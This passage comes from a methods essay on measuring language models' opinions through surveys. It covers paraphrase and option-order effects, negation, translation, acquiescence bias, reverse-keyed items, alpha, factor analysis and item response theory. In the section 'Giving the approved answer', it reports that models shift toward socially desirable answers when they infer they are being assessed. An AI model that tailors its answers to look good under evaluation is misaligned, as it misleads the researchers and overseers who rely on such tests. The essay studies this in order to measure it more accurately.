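If ten versions of the car statement produce seven 4s, two 3s and a 2, then C = 0.7. The formula counts the 3s and the 2 the same way, although only the 2 is on the other side of the midpoint from the 4s. It therefore helps to also report how many answers cross the midpoint and how far the mean moves.

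A model that samples its answers will also change them when the prompt stays the same. If two replies are drawn at random in the proportions of the earlier forty, they match with probability 0.05² + 0.20² + 0.60² + 0.15² = 0.425. So if the researcher took one reply from the original prompt and one from a paraphrase, she should expect them to differ 57.5% of the time even if the paraphrase had no effect. She needs to know how often replies to the same prompt differ before she can attribute any differences to the wording.

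Kamal and colleagues avoided this problem with greedy decoding. But when two options are almost tied, a tiny change in probability can switch the answer, and C counts that as a full change.

As with Hung's formats, more replies to one wording do not make up for having only one. Suppose the model's mean varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.30, while replies to any single wording vary with a standard deviation of 0.74. Four hundred replies to one wording leave a standard error of

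√(0.30² + 0.74²/400) = 0.30.

Forty replies to each of ten wordings cost about the same and give

√(0.30²/10 + 0.74²/400) = 0.10.

*Measuring the Machine* used between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each question, and its results became more stable as a result.

### Reversing the scale

The researcher now reverses the scale, so that 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree", and collects another forty replies. Their raw mean is 2.90. To put them back on the original scale she subtracts each from 6, which gives a recoded mean of 3.10. If the order had no effect, this would be close to 3.85. Instead,

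order-balanced estimate = (3.85 + 3.10) / 2 = 3.475

order effect = (3.85 − 3.10) / 2 = 0.375.

The first order raised the mean by 0.375 and the second lowered it by the same amount. If the new replies are about as spread out as the old ones, the difference of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.17, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who used only the reversed scale would have reported no clear stance, since 3.10 is within one standard error of neutral.

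In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a small model answered survey questions as members of various groups. When it played liberals, its average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reverse order. The balanced estimate is therefore 0.37, and order shifted the average by 0.11 in either direction. The study then reversed the order for half of the samples for every question so that the two effects would offset each other.

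Averaging results from both option orders does not always recover the model's stance. Suppose a model would average 4.5 on a five-point scale if it always responded to the statement, but it picks whichever option comes last in a fifth of its replies. Its average is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.6 with "strongly agree" last, and 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8 with "strongly disagree" last. The balanced estimate is 4.2, which is too close to neutral because it still includes the replies that ignored the statement, and those average 3 across the two orders.

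In the extreme case, no stance is left after balancing. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites an early finding that adjusting models' survey answers for order and labels moves them towards a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally popular. A model that answered purely by position or label would also produce a uniform distribution once the researcher shuffled the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner raised this problem in 2023, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*.

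Reversing the scale as above also changes two things at once. "Strongly agree" moves from last place to first, and its number changes from 5 to 1. The researcher can separate the two by also listing each version backwards, from 5 down to 1 (invented means, recoded so that higher always means more support for closure):

| | "Strongly agree" last | "Strongly agree" first |
|---|---|---|
| "Strongly agree" is 5 | 3.85 | 3.25 |
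| "Strongly agree" is 1 | 3.70 | 3.10 |

Moving agreement to first place lowers the mean by 0.60 in both rows, and changing its number lowers it by 0.15 in both columns, so position accounts for most of the 0.75 difference. In real models, either position or labeling may have the larger effect. *GYROval* cites 2024 experiments in which a preference for particular labels, such as the letter A, outweighed any preference for a place in the list.

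According to *GYROval*, position bias remains even when the prompt explains that the options are in random order or the model reasons before answering. It cites work by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the effect.

### Asking about a pair of statements in both orders

An average near the middle of a scale could mean that the model has no preference, or that it has been following the order of the options. Pairs of opposing statements can distinguish the two. The researcher offers "City centres should be closed to private cars" and "City centres should stay open to private cars" as A and B, asks the model to choose, and then swaps them. Four invented models might respond like this:

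| Chooses closure when it is A | Chooses closure when it is B | Average | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | A stance in favour of closure |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Indifference |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | Position bias: always chooses A |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | Leans towards closure, with some position bias |

The second and third models have the same average, so the researcher can distinguish them only by comparing results between the two orders. This requires several replies per order. With only one reply per order, the indifferent model would pick the same statement both times in half of all trials and would appear to have a stance.

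*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) applied this method to pairs of qualities that a future update might improve in a model. If a model chose a different quality when the order was swapped, the study counted the pair as a tie. It also gave each model a position-bias score, from 0 if order made no difference to 1 if the model always chose the same position. This score is necessary because ties pull every preference towards 50%, so a model that chooses mostly by position will seem to have mild preferences.

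A model with position bias can still follow the content. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), models compared pairs of responses against a list of criteria, in both orders. On the control pairs, where one response was clearly better by the criteria, the models chose correctly every time in both orders. On 1,345 pairs for which the criteria conflicted, the five models that ever chose the same response in both orders did so for only 4.6% to 13.1% of pairs. All 577 of these consistent choices went to the response that did better on more of the criteria.

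Position may therefore decide the answer when a model has little other basis for choosing. If the model picks A for the car statements in both orders but gets "Paris is in France" right in both, it can follow the format, and it probably has no view about cars strong enough to outweigh the effect of their order.

### How fragile models' answers are

Rupprecht and colleagues gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey and tested ten kinds of change to the question or the options, in over 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine models favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B was more than twenty times as likely to choose an option when it came last as when it came first. For most models, paraphrasing a question changed the answers more than replacing single words with synonyms did. Combining a paraphrase with reversed options was the most disruptive change for eight of the nine.

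They counted a question as fully robust only if the model's answers had exactly the same distribution before and after the change. This standard is strict, since one different reply can be enough to fail it. The preference for the last option does not depend on this standard and seems to be widespread. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, reports that the published version of the study covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews and finds the same preference in almost all the models.

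Instruction tuning makes answers steadier. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, each before and after instruction tuning, on 1,235 opinion questions from OpinionQA. Each question had five rewordings of its scale and six orderings of its options. The base models favoured early options, reacted to the labels, and sometimes moved from one end of the scale to the other on the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the responses by about half, which reduces their standard deviation by only about 30%.

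Removing the option labels made instruction-tuned models answer more consistently when the options were shuffled. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between a label and the option it stands for. They conclude that developers and researchers produce reliability through training and careful prompts. If an assistant consistently answers 4, this may therefore show that training has taught it to recognise two scales as equivalent, which is useful for measurement but is not evidence that the model held the view before training.

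The base models in this study tended to choose the first options, while the instruction-tuned models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested tended to choose the last. A researcher therefore can't reuse another study's correction and has to measure the order effect for her own model and format.

Opinion questions also seem to be more fragile than factual ones. Kamal and colleagues compared three sets of each, using instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Average consistency, as measured by C, was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. The gap depended heavily on the kind of change:

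| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The figures for option order should be read with caution, because the 0.328 may be partly an artefact of comparing answer letters instead of the options they stand for. A model that always chose "agree" would answer A, then D, then B as the shuffling moved that option around. Software that compared the letters would score this model as inconsistent, with a C as low as 0.25 if four orderings put "agree" in four different places. The paper describes tracking the correct answer through the shuffling where one exists, but it describes no equivalent step for opinion questions, which have no correct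 answer.

Without the option-order results, the averages are 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for opinion questions. This shrinks the gap from 0.062 to 0.046, and the largest remaining difference comes from formatting. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a model may use wording, labels or order as hints about how to respond when a question has no fixed answer. Near-ties may also contribute to the gap, since a model is more likely to give similar probabilities to "agree" and "disagree" than to two possible answers for the capital of France.

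Most of these results come from small open models or ones that developers have since replaced, and recent models can be much steadier. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked questions up to 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. All 33 answers were identical in 82.7% of question-model pairs. Listing an option first raised its share of answers by only 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5 mini was an exception in a yes-or-no format, where changing the order shifted its answers by up to 23.3 points.

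Some recent models still change their answers when the options are reordered. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had models answer as people with given characteristics. Reversing the options changed about 10% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on an American survey. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) excluded four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, because of excessive refusals, instability or order bias. Order effects have shrunk in many models since 2023, but researchers still have to check each model they use.

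### Negation and translation

To test negation, the researcher asks about "City centres should not be closed to private cars". A model that averages 3.85 on the original should average 6 − 3.85 = 2.15 on this version. Suppose it averages 2.95 instead, which recodes to 6 − 2.95 = 3.05. The combined estimate is the mean of 3.85 and 3.05, which is 3.45, and the wording effect is 0.40, the distance from that mean to either score.

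The model may tend to agree with statements, or it may have failed to process the "not". She can check the second possibility with facts. If the model accepts "Paris is in France" and rejects "Paris is not in France", it can handle the negation. She also shouldn't treat "City centres should stay open to private cars" as an exact negation, because someone who wants to close them only at rush hour could reasonably disagree with both statements.

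There is little evidence on negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a study by Braun (2025) that used 37,975 variations of questions such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree" in English, German and Polish. In English, the models leaned towards "no". This result may not hold for opinion items, because the models were classifying legal texts and "don't you agree" invites a yes without negating the statement itself.

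Translation has had more attention, with conflicting results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five changed order between English and each of the other languages, depending on the language and the axis. A model that scored to the left of another in English could therefore score to its right in Spanish. Some of these swaps were between models with very similar scores and may reflect little more than noise.

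A model's answers may differ between languages because of how the test was translated. The same study therefore repeated the test with independent Spanish and French versions. The broad pattern remained, but particular shifts changed in size and sometimes in direction. This supports the claim that the language of the test affects a model's answers, but not a claim as precise as a given model being half a point further left in French.

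*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* also describes earlier studies with conflicting results on the effect of language. Helwe and colleagues tested 15 models in 33 languages and found that changing the language spread the results about two and a half times as far as telling the model to adopt another nationality. Weeber and colleagues found negligible average differences between five western European languages on 239 statements. They had first discarded nine of their fifteen models for failing robustness checks, which may partly explain the disagreement, since models that pass are less likely to react to a translation. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found models only slightly more consistent in English.

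The language of a question, unlike the order of its options, can give the model a reason to change its answer. A model asked in Spanish may reasonably answer with Madrid or Bogotá in mind, where closure would have different consequences than in Houston, and it may also adopt a different character. Scores can be averaged over option orders without losing anything a user would care about, but it is better to report them separately for each language, because an average would hide that Spanish speakers get different advice.

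### People change their answers too

Defenders of questionnaires for models can reply that human answers are also unstable. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same political questions several times over four years. On some issues, many people seemed to have no real opinion and to change sides almost at random. Converse called such answers non-attitudes.

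John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a different explanation in 1992, arguing that most people have no ready-made answer to a survey question but hold a mixture of considerations that point in different directions. Someone asked about closing a city centre to cars may think of air quality one day and of a disabled relative who needs the car the next. The wording and the preceding questions influence which considerations come to mind, and therefore the answer. On this account, a person whose answers change may still have real, if mixed, views.

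We say that people have attitudes even if they build their answers on the spot, so instability alone is a poor reason to deny that models have stances. Models also aren't clearly less stable than people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated respondents with people who took the same survey twice, ten days apart. The people switched to the other side of the midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Respondents simulated with a Qwen model switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases under the standard methods and in 7.4% under the paper's own method. With a Gemma model, simulated respondents switched less often than people under nearly every method.

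The kinds of change that alter the answers are more informative. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked five models and a group of people to label texts for offensiveness or emotion, giving both the same modified instructions. A new set of labels changed both groups' answers. Spelling mistakes and reversed labels affected people less than they affected the models. The task was to judge texts, so the results are only indirect evidence about opinions.

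*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes an earlier comparison of survey answers with a similar result. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and found that the models generally did not show the biases that people show. Training on human feedback made the models less sensitive to changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that do not. People can also show the preference for the last option that Rupprecht and colleagues found in models, particularly when surveys are read aloud, but *Beyond Marginal Distributions* notes that order effects in people are generally modest.

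The order of whole questions can also matter. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked about affordable housing close to home and further away, in random order. The order shifted one of the main estimates by 0.10 to 0.37 in four models. Among people, the shift was 0.04, not distinguishable from zero. The study did not directly test the difference between models and people, so it cannot establish that the models were more sensitive to order.

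Question order sometimes affects people's answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him after Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between the two men was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second, presumably because respondents compared the second man with the first.

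Despite these shifts, the proportion of respondents who gave different answers about the two men was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Researchers have found a similar pattern in 72 datasets. Kang looked for it in a small Qwen model. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the model gave almost all its probability to one answer, which left little variation to compare with the human pattern. When a model is this close to certain, an order effect can also go undetected until it is large enough to flip the answer. Changing which letter stood for "yes" altered the result for four pairs.

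Zaller and Feldman's account can explain some of a model's inconsistency, but not all of it. If the model becomes less favourable when "banned" replaces "closed", the new word may have introduced a consideration about liberty, as it might for a person. A spelling mistake or a different letter beside "agree" introduces no such consideration. If the answer changes with these, the model is responding to the form of the question, and that variation should not count as a mixed view about cars.

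## Separating a position from a habit of answering

A model's answer can stay the same under paraphrase, reordering and translation without reflecting a position on the topic. A model that agrees with every statement it reads would pass all three checks, but it would also agree with the statement's negation. Psychologists call this habit a response bias, a tendency to pick one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, or yea-saying.

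### Writing statements that point both ways

The usual remedy is to mix forward-keyed items, where agreement counts towards the position, with reverse-keyed items, where it counts against. Personality questionnaires, for example, measure neuroticism with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". For the car question, the researcher might write five statements like the original and five like "Drivers should be free to take their cars into any city centre". A supporter of closure agrees with the first five and disagrees with the rest, while someone who agrees out of habit agrees with all ten.

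Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this into a formula. They write the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, θ is the trait (in our case, the stance on cars), b is the respondent's bias and ε is noise. Averaging over many items removes the noise. The forward mean F is then θ + b, and the reverse mean R is 2m − θ + b. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

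θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose the model averages 4.2 on the forward statements and 3.4 on the reversed ones. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model would look like a firm supporter of closure if we scored only the forward statements (4.2), and like a mild opponent if we scored only the reversed ones (6 − 3.4 = 2.6).

Ten statements are too few to determine this model's position. If its answers to statements of the same kind have a standard deviation of 0.8, each mean of five has a standard error of 0.36, and the trait and bias estimates each have a standard error of 0.25. The bias is then clearly above zero, but a trait score of 3.4 could easily come from a neutral model. Using thirty statements of each kind would reduce the standard error of both estimates to 0.10. Repeating the same ten statements would not reduce it,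 because the variation is between statements.

The formula also works only if the model understood the reversed statements. Suppose a model's true position is 4.2, it has no bias, and it misreads two in three of the reversed statements as forward ones. It answers the misread statements with 4.2 on average and the rest with 1.8, so the reverse mean is again 3.4. Both means are the same as the biased model's, so they cannot be used to tell the two models apart.

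*Probable but Not Valid* found both patterns when it tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. The models answered a work survey in the role of real employees. Solar Decide Flash agreed more than the employees did with both forward and reversed statements, by 3.4 and 3.7 human standard deviations, which looks like a habit of agreeing. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed slightly less than the employees with forward statements but 6.2 standard deviations more with reversed ones. For example, it averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", while the employees averaged 1.86. This looks like misreading. In seven of the 14 models, most of the extra agreement came from the reversed statements. A researcher who has no human answers for comparison can include reversed statements of fact with known answers.

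The formula can also make two smaller errors. The first occurs because the scale stops at 5. A model with a true trait score of 4.8 and a bias of 0.8 should average 5.6 on forward statements, but it can only average 5. Its average on reversed statements would be 2, so the formula would give a trait score of 4.5 and a bias of 0.5, both too low. The second error occurs when someone reasonably rejects both a statement and its rough opposite, which the formula would count as a bias towards disagreeing. Using many different statements makes this error less likely.

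### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait were reverse-keyed.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward mean will have a low reverse mean. If they differ mainly in bias, the two means will rise and fall together. When trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to ignore noise, the correlation between the two means is

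ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²),

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias across respondents and σ_θ² is the variance of the trait. Rearranging gives the share of the variation that is due to bias:

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_θ²) = (1 + ρ)/2.

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% between models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% between models. Five of the models gave every item the same number. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74, so bias accounted for roughly 78 to 87% of the variation between the remaining models.

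These percentages describe how models differ from one another, not what makes up any one answer. If every developer trained its assistant to be equally agreeable, the models would hardly differ in agreeableness, and even small biases would account for most of the variation. But the biases were not small, since the average person scored 0.09 on an index of average bias, compared with 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight models. The index also covered some risk questionnaires and tasks.

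Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against sycophancy as the cause, since a habit of pleasing the user should push every model towards agreement. Each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire but less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's bias on a personality test and subtract it from the model's answers about cars.

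Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found no general tendency to agree. Braun attributes the five models' lean towards "no" on English legal questions to a preference for the word itself, whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The published counts seem to fit better with the models rejecting the suggested answer more often, whether that meant saying "no" or "yes". When the question offered two neutral options, GPT-4o chose the second for 1,265 of the 3,394 questions. It gave the equivalent answer 1,977 times when that meant saying "no" to "do you agree", and 1,918 times when it meant saying "yes" to "do you disagree". The other four models shifted in the same direction both times. The neutral version may instead have favoured the first option because of its position.

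### Why a high Cronbach's alpha can mislead

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well its items hang together. They first recode the reversed items so that a high score always means more of the trait. If there are k items and the average correlation between pairs of them is r, then

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

A high alpha is supposed to mean that the items measure one thing, but that thing may be a bias. Suppose a group of models hold the same view on cars and differ only in how readily they agree. They respond to ten statements worded in the same direction, and their answers to any two statements correlate at 0.6. Alpha is 6 / (1 + 5.4) = 0.94, which most readers would consider excellent.

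Now suppose five of the ten statements are reversed, while the models and their habits stay the same. After recoding, the 20 pairs with the same keying still correlate at +0.6, but the 25 pairs with opposite keying correlate at −0.6, because recoding flips the bias in one of the two statements. The average correlation is therefore −0.07, and alpha falls to −1.67.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real tests. They added risk-taking scales and tasks, for a total of 29 instruments that each measured one trait or facet. Some had no reversed items, and others had equal numbers of forward and reversed items. Across these instruments, the share of reversed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. When all or nearly all items were forward-keyed, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. When the items were balanced, the average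 correlation between them was close to zero and alpha was negative, as low as −0.52 on one task.

The same thing happened in tasks with choices instead of statements. If the risky lottery is always labeled B, a model that always picks B looks like a consistent risk-taker. Labeling the risky lottery A in some problems and B in others is the equivalent of reversing an item.

The researchers also tested explanations for the pattern other than bias. They varied the prompts in ten ways, including reversing the whole answer scale and reading the answers from token probabilities, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. The correlation was nearly the same for small and large models. Trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain the pattern either, because the Big Five results hardly changed when the researchers left out reversed items containing a negation.

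Anyone choosing the items can therefore influence the result. With the means in our example, the model would score as a supporter of closure on a scale of forward statements and as an opponent on a scale of reversed statements. If models differed mainly in bias, each scale could still have a high alpha.

### How far the result reaches

The questionnaires covered personality and risk-taking, and many of their items, such as "I like to go to parties", describe a life that a model does not have. A model has little to go on when answering these, so habit may influence its answers more. Statements about public policy at least make sense when put to a model. The biases were also larger on the risk instruments than on the personality test, so there is no reason to expect exactly 81 to 90% for opinions. The result is a strong reason to reverse half the items in an opinion scale, but we can't infer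 from it how biased the answers to any given scale are.

Stronger models had less bias, though the evidence is thin. Among the 46 open-weight models (1 to 70 billion parameters), bias fell only slightly with size, and not significantly for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on two traits and was about double it on two others. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers queried them in April and May 2026, before several newer releases.

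The main analysis used greedy decoding, which could exaggerate the bias of a model that only slightly prefers 4 to 3. Meyer and colleagues doubt that sampling would change the results much, given the size of the effects.

The formula accounts for only one habit of answering. It has no term for a preference for the middle of the scale, which would pull every trait score towards neutral, or for the ends, which would make a mild view look strong. A model that gives the same answer to every item gets a trait score of exactly 3, the same as a model that has weighed the arguments and come out neutral. A researcher who finds a score near 3 with a large bias should report that she could not detect a position.

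### Giving the approved answer

Reversed items do not help when a model gives whichever answer people would approve of. Suppose a model is trained to describe itself as kind. It agrees with "I make people feel at ease" and disagrees with "I insult people", just as a kind person would. Its mean is then high on the forward items and low on the reversed ones, and the formula attributes the whole difference to the trait.

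Psychologists call the tendency to give approved answers social desirability. Meyer and colleagues point out that it would appear as variation in the trait, so it cannot explain the bias they found. But if training pushed every model towards the approved answer by the same amount, it would shift all their trait scores together without adding to the variation.

*Probable but Not Valid* describes a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models moved their Big Five answers towards the desirable end when they could infer that someone was assessing them. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, notes that this bias grows with a model's capability. The response bias that reversed items detect seems to shrink with capability, so a strong model could pass that check easily while its score mostly reflects the answers it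 has recognised as desirable on a test.

For the car scale, the researcher can write some statements in which the position and the approved answer differ. "City centres should be closed to private cars even if some small shops fail" is a statement for closure, and "People who live far from a bus stop should be allowed to drive into the centre" is one against it. If the model supports closure only when the statement sounds harmless, the original statement measured tact. The researcher can also make the questions look less like a test, for instance by putting them in ordinary requests for advice.

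### Whether the items belong together

A scale may also fail because its items correlate in people but not in models. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would explain which answers rise and fall together. An item's loading on a factor is how strongly the item is related to that factor. The Big Five are factors that psychologists have repeatedly found in people's answers.

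*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) estimated factor loadings from models' answers and found that they differed substantially from human ones. Either the models do not have personality in the human sense, or the test measures something other than personality when a model takes it.

Separating a position from a habit of answering matters whenever a study places models and people on the same scale. *Position* (2025) explains that such comparisons need measurement invariance, meaning that the items measure the same thing in both groups. Suppose a one-point rise in support for closure raises people's answers to a statement by 0.8 points but models' answers by only 0.2. If neutral respondents of both kinds answer 3, then an answer of 3.4 indicates support half a point above neutral for a person and two points above neutral for a model. Answers to that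 statement would be very weak evidence for a claim that a model is "greener than the average voter".

Researchers often compare two sets of loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient. For loadings a and b on the same items, it is

φ = Σab / √(Σa² · Σb²).

A φ of 1 means that the two sets of loadings are proportional, and many researchers treat 0.95 or more as a sign that the factors are the same. But φ is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size. If three items load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in models, the order is reversed, yet φ is 1.45 / 1.49 = 0.97.

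Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, dealt with this by shuffling the items 500 times and checking how high φ came out by chance. They had 37 models answer four work questionnaires as real Lithuanian employees:

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
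| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

(For work performance, the analysis gave a usable solution for only 30 of the 37 models. A few models also lacked one on the last two questionnaires, and the table counts them as failures.) The engagement questionnaire has the highest φ, but its evidence is much weaker than the performance questionnaire's because shuffled items match nearly as well. Models therefore reproduce some human factors, at least when they answer as people, but a raw φ alone does not establish this.

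Part of the problem may be that the items were written for people. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things assistants actually do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The responses formed five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. The factors held up when Contreras split the data in half, and none of them matched a Big Five trait.

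Even so, the scores correlated at only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two resulting rankings of the models were unrelated. Contreras wrote about half the direct statements as reverse-keyed items, but scored each item in the direction it turned out to load, so a shared habit of agreeing could still have raised the alphas.

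### Weighting political statements

An ordinary scale score gives every statement the same weight. Item response theory, which many educational tests use, estimates how much each item reveals. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a particular response to item j is

Pr = exp(a_j(θ − β_j)) / (1 + exp(a_j(θ − β_j))).

Here θ is the respondent's position, β_j is the position at which the response is 50% likely, and a_j is how sharply the item separates respondents on either side of that point. For an item with β = 0 and a = 1.5, the probability rises from 18% for a respondent at −1 to 82% for one at +1. If a is 0.3, it rises only from 43% to 57%, so the researcher learns little about the respondent's position from the answer.

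Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, applied this to 105 statements about American politics. They tested GPT-3.5, the small Llama 3.2 1B, and versions of each they had trained to be liberal or conservative. The models replied in free text, and another model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

The first stage of the analysis used the formula above to predict whether a language model would avoid the question. The second stage used only the remaining answers and gave each step on the agreement scale its own threshold, so that going from "disagree" to "agree" could take a bigger change in position than going from "agree" to "strongly agree".

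The original GPT-3.5 avoided 92.55% of the statements, and the original Llama avoided 55.02%. When they did answer, both models' positions were between those of their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies reported.

Measuring avoidance separately from position improves on forced choice, but the conclusion about ideology is weaker. GPT-3.5's position is based on about 8 of the 105 statements in each run, and a model that avoids the rest may not be neutral on them. The scale is also relative to the two versions that the researchers trained, so a score halfway between them is neutral only if both are equally far from the centre. The models are also old, and Llama 3.2 1B was one of the five that gave Meyer and colleagues the same number for every item.

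Item response theory does not remove response bias by itself, so it needs reversed statements as much as an ordinary scale does. If all the statements were forward-keyed, those with the highest weights could be the ones that best measure a readiness to agree.

### One respondent or a population

Alpha, factor analysis and item response theory all use differences between respondents, so the researcher has to decide what counts as a respondent. Wachter and colleagues collected 105 replies to each statement from each of six models and counted them as 630 responses, to meet the rule of thumb of at least five responses per item. But 105 runs of one model are not equivalent to 105 people with separate views. Contreras also had repeated runs but weighted them so that each model counted once, which left 25 respondents. Meyer and colleagues counted each model as one respondent from the start.

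A third choice is to count each persona as a respondent, as studies of synthetic survey samples do. This can reverse the result. Suppose Model A has a bias of +1 and Model B a bias of −1, and each answers the car scale once as a cyclist and once as a driver. The cyclist's position is 4 and the driver's is 2:

| | Forward mean | Reverse mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model A as a cyclist | 5 | 3 |
| Model A as a driver | 3 | 5 |
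| Model B as a cyclist | 3 | 1 |
| Model B as a driver | 1 | 3 |

Within each model, the persona with the higher forward mean has the lower reverse mean, as it should if the personas hold different positions. But the forward and reverse means average 4 and 4 for model A, and 2 and 2 for model B, so between models they rise together. The same four rows therefore suggest pure trait if the researcher compares personas within a model, and pure bias if the researcher compares the models' averages.

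Two large studies seem to disagree, probably because one tested models in their default state and the other gave them personas. Meyer and colleagues found that forward and reversed answers correlated positively across default models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found negative correlations in all 31 models they checked, each of which had answered as a range of employees. Their 37 models agreed with items only slightly more than the real employees did, by 0.24 human standard deviations on average. A model can follow a persona's views on both forward and reversed items and still have its own bias when it has no persona.

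The personas' answers also stayed closer to the middle of the scale than people's did, and alpha was higher than the human value in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale. Most models were at least as repeatable as people, but a simple classifier could tell each model's personas from real respondents almost perfectly.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored each sample from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the full human data, including the distributions of answers and the correlations between them. The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the employees it was imitating scored 0.89. A statistical simulation that used only other employees' answers, without the wording of the questions, scored 0.82. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that in the first version of the audit, the researchers forgot to reverse the models' answers to reverse-keyed items before comparing them with people's.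 Correcting this changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. To say that one model favours closure more than another, a researcher needs many models, each counted once. To say that a model's view holds across conversations, she needs many runs of that model. To simulate a city's residents, she needs many personas. She doesn't need a population to find where one model stands, because its mean scores on forward- and reverse-worded statements give both its position and its response bias. The margin of error depends mainly on how many different statements she wrote.

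## Scoring stance and confidence in free text

Most of the scores so far came from an option the model picked itself. Suppose the researcher instead asks the model to advise a town council, and it writes three paragraphs that cite the benefit of cleaner air, note the possible harm to shopkeepers and suggest a trial closure on Saturdays. This is closer to what a user would see, but a person or program then has to score how far the text leans towards closure and how confident it sounds, and this scoring adds its own errors.

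### Turning a reply into a stance score

The usual starting point is a written rubric, which describes the kind of reply that earns each score. For the car statement it might look like this:

| Score | The reply |
|---|---|
| +2 | Recommends closure with no major conditions |
| +1 | Leans towards closure, or recommends a limited version |
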